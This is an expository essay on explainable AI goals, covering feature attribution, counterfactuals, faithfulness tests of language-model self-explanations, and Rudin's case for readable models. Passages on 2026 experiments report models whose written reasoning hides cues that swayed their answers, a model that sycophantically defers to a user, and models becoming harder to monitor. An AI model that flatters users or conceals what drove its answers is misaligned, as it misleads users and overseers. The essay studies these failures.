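# Design goals for explainable AI: trustworthiness, transferability, confidence, fairness and resistance to manipulation

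## What AI explanations are and what they are meant to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. For most of its history, those systems have been prediction models, which take facts about a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a borrower's income, and return a score or a category. Developers fit such a model to a large set of past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result may contain millions of adjustable numbers whose joint effect nobody can follow. Researchers call this kind of model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret, however simple they are. Researchers have since begun to study large language models, which generate text, because these models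 can write out reasons for their own answers.

People want AI explanations for different purposes. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a diagnosis. A developer wants to know where the system will break, a regulator wants to know whether it discriminates, and someone a bank has turned down wants to know what to do about it. An explanation that serves one of them well can be useless to another, so the field has several design goals and no single measure of success.

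### An invented loan model

A small example makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. Suppose a lender scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years at address

Income is in tens of thousands and debt is in years of income, so someone who earns 30,000 and owes 30,000 has an income of 3 and a debt of 1. If they moved house a year ago, they score 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. The lender refuses the loan because it only approves applicants who score 5 or more.

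### Models that people can read

This refusal needs no special method to explain it because the formula is an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Short decision trees and short lists of if-then rules are also inherently interpretable. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes the approach as constraining the form a model may take. Developers can require that the model use few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, or that the score always rise with income.

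Rudin argues for such models largely by criticizing the alternative, the post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. A post-hoc explanation has to differ from the model somewhere, because if it matched everywhere, the lender could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which kind of case they are looking at. Even an explanation whose outputs closely match the model's can mislead people about how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, and anyone who took it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race.

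Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, she reports, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 papers that they completed in December 2019, agree about well-structured data. But they think readable models do lose accuracy when the pattern is complicated and the data are rich enough to learn it from. Readability also depends partly on size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a weighted sum over thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for a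 lender with a dozen features to choose from, but much weaker for a system that writes text, because no readable model of similar ability exists.

### Feature attribution

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a black box. A feature attribution explains an output by giving each input feature a number for its share in that output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known ways to compute one.

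Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They start from the observation that a model can be hopelessly complicated as a whole and still be nearly straight close to any one case, as a curve is under a magnifying glass. The procedure makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the black box on every copy. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. In symbols, the explanation of case x is the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

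$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black box, and z runs over the altered copies. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as z gets further from x. The first part adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the black box and the simple model, each multiplied by its weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features.

The original loan formula is already a weighted sum, so with the features left as numbers, LIME would return the weights 2, −3 and 1 around every applicant. On a curved model, the weights differ from one applicant to the next, and each set holds only for similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways this can fail. If the model bends sharply even near the case, no weighted sum will fit it. The features used in the explanation can also be too limited to express the model's reason. For example, if a classifier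 labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of the image patches that mattered cannot express that reason.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The features play the part of the members. What they divide is the gap between the model's output for this case and a reference output, which, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes, is in practice either the model's average output or its output for some chosen baseline input. The share of feature i is

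$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

F is the full set of features, and f(S) is the output when the model has the applicant's actual values only for the features in S. The bracket is the change in the output from adding feature i to S. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every possible order of adding the features.

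For a weighted sum whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee show that all this reduces to the weight times the distance from the average. Let the average applicant earn 35,000, owe half a year's income and have three years at the address, for a score of 8.5. The refused applicant's Shapley values are then:

- income: 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1
- debt: −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5
- years at address: 1 × (1 − 3) = −2

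They add up to −4.5, which is exactly the distance from 8.5 down to 4.

Averaging over orders matters only when features interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 3 points from anyone who owes at least a year's income and has been at their address for less than two years. Starting from the average applicant, changing only the debt or only the time at the address does not trigger the deduction. Whichever feature comes later in the order therefore receives the full 3-point deduction. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each receives an extra −1.5 points on average.

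Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is that, once the meaning of f(S) is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The shares must add up to the output (local accuracy). An absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall (consistency). The theorem does not settle which attribution is right, though people sometimes present it that way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that it leaves open how to define f(S), and the attributions depend on that definition. In the loan case, if the reference is changed to a borderline success with the same income and debt as the refused applicant, but two years at the address and a score of exactly 5, the attributions become 0, 0 and −1. The model and the applicant have not changed, but the whole refusal is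 now attributed to the address.

The formula can also be impractical to compute because it runs over every subset of features. That means 8 subsets for the loan model and more than a billion for a model with thirty features. Developers therefore use estimates, many of which assume that features are independent, though income and debt rarely are.

### Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant may have little use for a number such as −1.5 as an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling such people about a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 might be told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it,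 and show them what to change next time. None of this requires describing the inside of the model, which suits both companies with trade secrets and applicants with no training in statistics.

In the loan case an income of 35,000 would have brought approval. So would paying off a third of the debt, or waiting another year at the same address. All of these are correct, and someone has to choose which to send. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change, and so they need a measure of distance between the real applicant x and the altered one x′. They suggest

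$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people in the data typically differ on feature k. The division matters a good deal. Without it, the three changes have sizes 0.5, 0.33 and 1, and the nearest counterfactual is the one about debt. Suppose instead that the typical deviations are 1 for income, 0.2 for debt and 2.5 for years at address. The sizes become 0.5, 1.67 and 0.4, and the applicant hears about the address. Wachter and colleagues accept that no distance is right for every purpose. They recommend sending several counterfactuals, with an eye to which features the person can actually alter.

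Wachter and colleagues also accept that the method treats features as if each could change alone. But the loan model measures debt in years of income, so a raise automatically lowers the debt figure too, and an income of about 33,500 would in fact have been enough. They reply that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without one, for instance to someone checking a file for errors. This is a fair defence of using counterfactuals to check and contest a decision, but a weaker defence of using them as advice about what to do next.

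### Self-explanations

If the lender asks a language model for a decision on the application, with reasons, the model might reply that the debt is too high for the income. This is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a language model states in words for its own answer, either after the answer or as a chain of written steps before it. A self-explanation takes almost no effort to produce, and anyone can read it.

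It is much less clear what a self-explanation describes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to a record of how it reached that answer. They judge self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", where faithfulness means how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Other recent results are more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best models corrected roughly a third of an observer's wrong predictions about the model's behaviour, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming a change to the input that actually flips their answer. Self-explanations evidently carry some information about the model,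 but a reader cannot tell how much from the wording alone. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, had already argued that with explanations in general, the end user may be unable to tell a report of the actual decision process from a rationalisation that merely fits the decision.

### Where the goals come from

Lipton asked why people want explanations. To measure accuracy, a lender needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. If people know a model's accuracy and still ask for reasons, they must care about something accuracy doesn't measure. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to express as a number that a computer can maximise.

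Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort internet newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so no accuracy score on them could have revealed the classifier's reliance on these words.

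Lipton found five aims in the literature: trust, causality (finding real causes in the data), transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He criticized how papers used these terms, especially trust. If trust only means believing that a model performs well, a good accuracy figure should be enough and explanations are unnecessary. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model, but people can feel at ease for no good reason. Lipton thought it was more useful to define trust as the belief that a model will do well on the real objective in real conditions. He suggested that people should also ask which cases the model gets wrong. It is safer to hand control to a model that fails only where humans also fail than to one that fails where a human would have been right.

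In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reach a similar view by different reasoning. They argue that the need for explanation arises when people have stated a problem incompletely, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every way a credit model might discriminate. They see no need for explanations where the stakes are low or where long use has shown that a system works, as with sorting mail by postal code.

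Their more lasting contribution is a scheme for testing explanations at three levels:

- **Application-grounded** tests use real people on the real task. Loan officers would decide real files with and without explanations, and the researcher would count the errors they catch.
- **Human-grounded** tests use people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. Participants might see an explanation and an applicant and predict the model's decision, or name a change that would reverse it.
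- **Functionally grounded** tests use no people, only a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation.

The methods further down this list cost less but provide weaker evidence. A formal proxy, such as brevity, is useful only if earlier experiments with people have linked it to a benefit. An explanation may be short because it omits the feature that decided the case.

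### Nine goals and five groups of people

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues extended the list of aims to nine and attached an audience to each.

| Goal | What people want from the explanation | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Grounds for expecting the model to act as intended | Domain experts, affected users |
| Causality | Leads on possible causes, for further testing | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
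| Transferability | The limits of the model, and knowledge to reuse elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Information that supports a decision | Everyone |
| Confidence | Information on how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | A view of what drives a result, for ethical review | Affected users, regulators |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in development | Product owners, managers, affected users |
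| Interactivity | The ability to adjust the model and work with it | Domain experts, affected users |
| Privacy awareness | A view of what the model has captured and stored | Affected users, regulators |

Researchers have studied some of these goals much more than others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list more than a hundred works under informativeness and about fifty under transferability, compared with fifteen under confidence, fourteen under fairness, nine under trustworthiness and one under privacy awareness.

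Some of their definitions are loose. Trustworthiness concerns "whether a model will act as intended when facing a given problem". Explanations help transferability by "elucidating the boundaries that might affect a model". Confidence is "a generalization of robustness and stability". For fairness, they describe explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models", which is too strong, since someone can learn from an explanation that a model is unfair and still not fix it.

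In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish users (such as loan officers), developers, affected parties (such as applicants), deployers, who decide to bring a system into use, and regulators. From more than 100 publications, they drew 29 things that these groups want. They found that most of the publications only asserted that explanations would provide these things, while a minority had tested it. Some of the 29 are familiar terms with new meanings. "Confidence", for example, is a feeling in the user, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it for a quality of the system. Either can exist without the other, so it is better to call the user's feeling "certainty". Trust is likewise the user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, which may or may not deserve the user's trust.

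Langer and colleagues also argue that explanations work only through understanding. A method supplies information, which changes what a person understands, and that understanding may then satisfy what the person wanted. They distinguish two senses of "satisfy". A goal is substantially satisfied when the system has the desired property, such as fairness. It is epistemically satisfied when the person can tell whether the system has that property. Explanations help mainly with epistemic satisfaction. For example, a regulator might learn from an attribution that years at address counted heavily against applicants, but learning this doesn't change the formula.

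Resistance to manipulation is not one of the nine goals, though the same works discuss it elsewhere. Under transferability, Lipton notes that borrowers can improve a credit rating without becoming any better at repaying, for example by asking for higher credit limits, and that this may make the rating less predictive. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss confidentiality and hostile attacks separately, as research challenges, and note that information from explanations can help an attacker find the input that will fool a model. Langer and colleagues briefly mention that explaining a low score on a recruitment test could let later candidates game it. The nine goals are all benefits that an explanation might bring, while resistance to manipulation limits how much an explanation can safely reveal, which is probably why it was left out. For example, the refused applicant who learns that one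 more year at the address would have been enough can wait a year or overstate their time there on the next form.

### Properties of the model, the explanation and the user

The lists mix different kinds of goals. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026) sorts goals by what would have to change to meet them: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation as a piece of communication, the people involved, or the surrounding institutions. Fairness and safety belong to the system, faithfulness to the method, trust and satisfaction to people, and accountability to institutions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the same distinction by excluding fairness from its criteria, on the ground that fairness tests assess the model's behaviour.

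The distinction matters in practice because faults in different places need different repairs. If the lender discovers that people who move often for work repay as reliably as everyone else, it has to change the formula, which is penalising them for no reason. If it only made the refusal letter clearer, it would turn away just as many of them. Zhang and colleagues warn against trying to fix a biased system through its explanation interface.

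If instead the formula is sound but the letters give income as the reason when the address decided the case, the lender needs another explanation method. Retraining the model would waste effort and might make a good model worse. An applicant may also misread an accurate letter, taking "an income of 35,000 would have brought approval" as a promise about next year, when the lender may be using a new formula. In that case, the wording needs to be improved and tested on applicants.

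Some goals fall into more than one of these categories. Confidence concerns both the model's score, which should not change much when an input barely changes, and the explanation, which can change sharply even when the score does not. Zhang and colleagues argue that some goals also depend on others; trust, for example, is worth little without faithfulness. A developer can increase users' trust with fluent, agreeable explanations without making the model more reliable. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations to placate people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

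## Trustworthiness: whether an explanation shows how the system will act

A lender that asks whether its loan model is trustworthy wants to know whether the model will treat future applicants as intended. Explanations of past decisions can help answer this only if they are faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually led to each decision. Suppose the refusal letters give low income as the reason when, in most cases, the deciding factor was a short time at the address. A manager who reads two hundred letters will conclude that the model rejects people who earn too little, and will wrongly predict its decisions on many future applicants who have just moved house.

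Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no record of how a black-box model reached its output to compare with the explanation. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and seeing whether the result fits the explanation.

### Removing the features an explanation names

If an explanation names debt as the reason for a refusal, the obvious test is to take the debt out and run the model again. In a table of figures, "taking out" usually means putting a typical value in place of the real one. In a text, it means deleting words. Two common measures work this way. Let s be the strength of the model's support for the output, x the full input and R the set of features that the explanation names:

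$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the features it names greatly reduces the model's confidence in its answer. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning that confidence drops very little when the model is given only those features.

The two tests would agree on the original loan formula, but they give different results when features interact. Suppose the lender deducts 3 points from anyone who owes at least a year's income or has been at their address for less than two years. Both conditions apply to the refused applicant, who now scores 1, while the average applicant still scores 8.5. Suppose also that the explanation names only debt. If the tester replaces the applicant's debt with the average value, the score rises by just 1.5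 points, because the short time at the address still triggers the deduction, so debt seems hardly to have mattered. But if the tester keeps the applicant's debt and sets everything else to average, the score falls from 8.5 to 4, which is more than half of the gap between the two applicants. Both measurements are correct, because the debt alone is enough to cause most of the gap, even though removing it would close little of it.

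Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such disagreements can reverse a ranking. They constructed a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three attributions for the same output. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used each attribution's two highest-ranked features. They also used a third measure, infidelity, which treats the attribution φ as a forecast of how the score will respond to a change I in the input, and averages the squared error:

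$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure, so a developer who is free to choose the measure can decide which attribution comes out ahead. The example proves that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real models.

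To find out why criteria disagree, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published ones in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Two of the eight check whether the attribution's numbers track changes in the score. Three check whether disturbing the named features changes the score, and three check whether the score stays about the same when only the other features change or disappear. On their reading, the criteria measure different properties, rather than one property with varying accuracy. A list of important features can mean that the output depends on them or that they would have been enough to produce it, and the list alone doesn't show which. People therefore have to decide what they are using the explanation to assert before they can choose a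 test. This seems right, and it implies that when sellers of explanation software call a method "faithful", the claim means little until they name the criterion.

Their main case is the letter that US lenders must send to people they refuse. The law requires it to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this method works badly. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, 2 to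 each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking reasons by what a single correction would achieve doesn't always work either. In the loan example above, either condition triggers the deduction, so correcting one leaves it in place, and the ranking would attribute none of the deduction to either condition. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open but are firmer about the reference applicant. The letter explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, and one of the regulator's own examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Both facts support using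 a borderline applicant as the reference rather than the one in the bank's illustration, who was at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

Removal tests also create strange inputs. A sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may change for that reason alone. Retraining the model without the features avoids this problem, but the tester is then examining a different model.

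### Randomising the model and planting a known reason

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, which highlights the pixels that mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by changing the model while keeping the input the same. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that shows what the network learned ought to change beyond recognition. The maps from some methods did, but those from others, notably guided backpropagation, still looked much like the originals, because guided backpropagation was mostly tracing edges in the picture. Rudin makes the related complaint that the saliency map of why a photograph might show a Siberian husky can look essentially the same as the map of why it might show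 a transverse flute.

Randomisation can only expose failures. A method whose output changes with the weights may still describe them wrongly.

A stricter test applies the explanation method to a model whose workings the tester already knows, such as the original loan formula. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant lost the most points for address and the fewest for income, so a method that ranked income as the most important factor would fail. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in this way on classifiers that used at most ten words for any one text, and it found more than 90% of the words that mattered. Testers can only do this with models simple enough to read, but people need explanation methods for models that are too complex to read.

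Researchers can give a language model a known reason to change its answer by adding a cue to the question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its written reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this kind of test becomes less useful as models improve, because it measures nothing when a model ignores the cue.

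### Predicting behaviour on a new input

Simulatability tests avoid that problem and come closer to what the lender wanted to know. They measure directly whether an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Explain.** The model decides a case and gives a reason. It refuses the applicant because the debt is too high.
2. **Alter.** The tester changes the case, for instance by halving the debt.
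3. **Predict.** An observer who has seen the original case, the decision and the explanation predicts the decision on the altered case. Under the original loan formula the new score is 5.5, so the right prediction is approval.
4. **Compare.** The observer also makes a prediction without the explanation. The tester then runs the model on the altered case and marks both predictions.

The control matters because many altered cases are easy to guess. An observer who is right 90% of the time with explanations may have been right 88% of the time without them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore measures the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver, under the name Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

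$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An NSG of 100% means observers with explanations predict perfectly, and a negative NSG means the explanations mislead them.

The result depends heavily on how the tester alters the case. Changing a single feature cannot show whether the explanation captures how features combine. Changing too much tests the observer's guesses about the model's other beliefs. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by saying that it compared their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what the model believes about dollar bills, because the explanation doesn't cover them.

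### What the experiments of 2026 found

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* took its altered cases from real records. It covered 18 language models from five families (GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3) and seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Each of the 7,000 test pairs had two records that differed in at most two features. No people took part, and the observers were five language models, some of which were also among the 18.

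Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Every observer made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones.

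An explanation might help an observer predict a model's answers without reporting anything from inside the model, since any sensible remark about heart disease could help. To test this, the experiment replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. For GPT-5, NSG was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. This small advantage is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so the headline figure overstates faithfulness.

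Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both models and people as judges. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained their answers. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, for example by changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 31 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so some of this gain may come from judges attempting questions they would otherwise have skipped.

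Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy before they saw the explanations and 63.4% afterwards, a gain of 14 correct predictions on 700 questions, which chance could easily produce. Their certainty rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth report a consistent improvement for both models and people, but this overstates the human results, because accuracy fell slightly on one kind of altered question and did not change on another. Their model judge was also a poor substitute for the volunteers, matching their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

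The volunteers' notes suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when it offered a vivid detail that didn't help them answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

Researchers can also train a model to give more informative reasons. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it to state that a cue had influenced the answer, and the researchers trained the model on the versions that passed. They used gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, on questions about general knowledge, logic, ethics and law.

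Most of the tests used planted cues. Hase and Potts scored these tests by taking the square root of the product of two rates: how often a reader of the reasoning detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often the reader correctly finds no influence. The score therefore falls if the reasoning omits a real influence or reports one that didn't exist. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On the logic questions, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing the models to be faithful was much less effective than training them.

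In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last donut and suggests that this was not a serious offence. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons of its own. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer. The model was just as sycophantic, but its explanation had become faithful. This is still progress for someone judging the system, because they can now see that the model is deferring to the user.

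The gains did not generalise well. On ordinary altered questions without cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, with no added help from the reasoning. Training on persuasive cues did not carry over to ordinary questions, or vice versa. Training Qwen3-235B raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as marking it as incorrect.

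### Where the experiments conflict

Findings differ most clearly on the effect of model size. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, larger Qwen3 models gave steadily more informative explanations, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Hase and Potts found that, before training, the largest Qwen3 model they used was no better than the smallest at revealing the influence of cues, with both scoring 35%. Both results can hold, since explaining a diagnosis and disclosing deference to a cue are different skills, but a larger model can't be assumed to disclose more about what influenced its answer.

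The two studies also differ on how much written reasons help with ordinary questions. Before training, access to the reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by about 1.5 points on two of the datasets that Hase and Potts used, compared with 3.8 to 10.8 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The gap is probably partly because Hase and Potts kept only altered questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not predict the model's answers by relying on its own. Their results also weaken the objection that cue tests are becoming useless, because the cues they used in training still changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to general knowledge questions.

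The most important conflict for design is between results from model observers and results from human observers. If language models learn a lot from an explanation and people learn almost nothing, a developer who tests only with models will overestimate how much users learn from it. The human evidence comes from one small study of an old model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All these experiments also depend on reasons that a model writes down, but frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

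### Rudin's case for readable models

An inherently interpretable model makes most of this testing unnecessary. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful, and if the model is small enough, anyone can work out its output by hand. Rudin's main example is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

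A program called CORELS produced these rules from data. It searches for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{cases the list gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 pieces of information.

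Rudin argues that the longer form is itself harmful. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know it is missing. They could see the omission at once if the rules were on a single page. The secrecy doesn't make COMPAS more accurate either. According to its documentation, the model would be readable if its owner published it.

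She concedes that readable models take more computing and expert time to build, but argues that a flawed model costs more in high-stakes decisions. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of the readable alternatives.

The best reply is that reading a model shows what it computes, but trustworthiness also depends on whether those computations give good results. For example, we need data to tell whether the three rules predict arrests correctly in another county. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, adds that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one. This is a good argument against preferring readable models however inaccurate they are, but it has little force against Rudin's proposals, which apply where the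 two kinds of model perform alike. The milder proposal is especially hard to reject for a loan model, because the lender only has to build the readable alternative and publish the comparison.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

There is a practical case for post-hoc explanations when no adequate readable model exists. People use many descriptions that are inaccurate in detail. They judge a map of an underground railway, for example, by whether it gets them to their destination. On this view, an explanation need not retrace the model's computation, provided that it helps people predict the model better or catch more of its mistakes. Hong and Roth take roughly this view, setting aside whether self-explanations are faithful and asking whether they help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* goes further and defines a faithful explanation as one that is useful for prediction.

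The defence is strongest when someone can check the explanation before acting on it. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, the researchers could count how often the word occurred in each class, so a false lead would have wasted only a few minutes.

Defending explanations as useful on average is harder when the reader is an applicant or a doctor, who usually has one case and no way to check. Rudin's objection that readers can't spot the exceptions in a mostly correct explanation applies fully to them. The leading language models' explanations raised observers' accuracy overall but still led every observer to the wrong prediction in 6% to 9% of cases. A defender can answer that decisions without explanations go wrong too, so an explanation that helps on balance is worth having. That answer depends on a measured benefit to the people who will use the explanation,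 and in the one experiment here with human observers, the measurable effect was on how sure they felt.

The fact that explanations are useful in one setting is also poor evidence that they will be useful in another. Explanations can help with questions about diabetes but omit that a user's opinion changed the answer to a different question. A tester who had asked only about diabetes would miss this omission.

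### Watching what the system does

Shen argues that evidence about a system's behaviour is what justifies trusting it, and that the search for reasons is misdirected. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients come to trust a pacemaker by checking their pulse for a while. Regulators base drug approvals on trials, even when the biological theory behind a drug is excellent.

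The argument starts from what Shen calls a trust contract, which states the cases a system will meet, the tasks it must perform and the standard for success. For the loan model, a contract might cover next year's applicants in one region and require that fewer than 3% of approved borrowers default. An assessor collects "behaviour certificates", each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the system behaves, and estimates the probability that the system will fulfil the contract. Anyone who can run the model at will on the relevant cases can make that estimate, so seeing inside the model is unnecessary. For complicated systems, seeing inside is also not enough, because no general method can determine a program's behaviour from its code, which is why programmers run tests.

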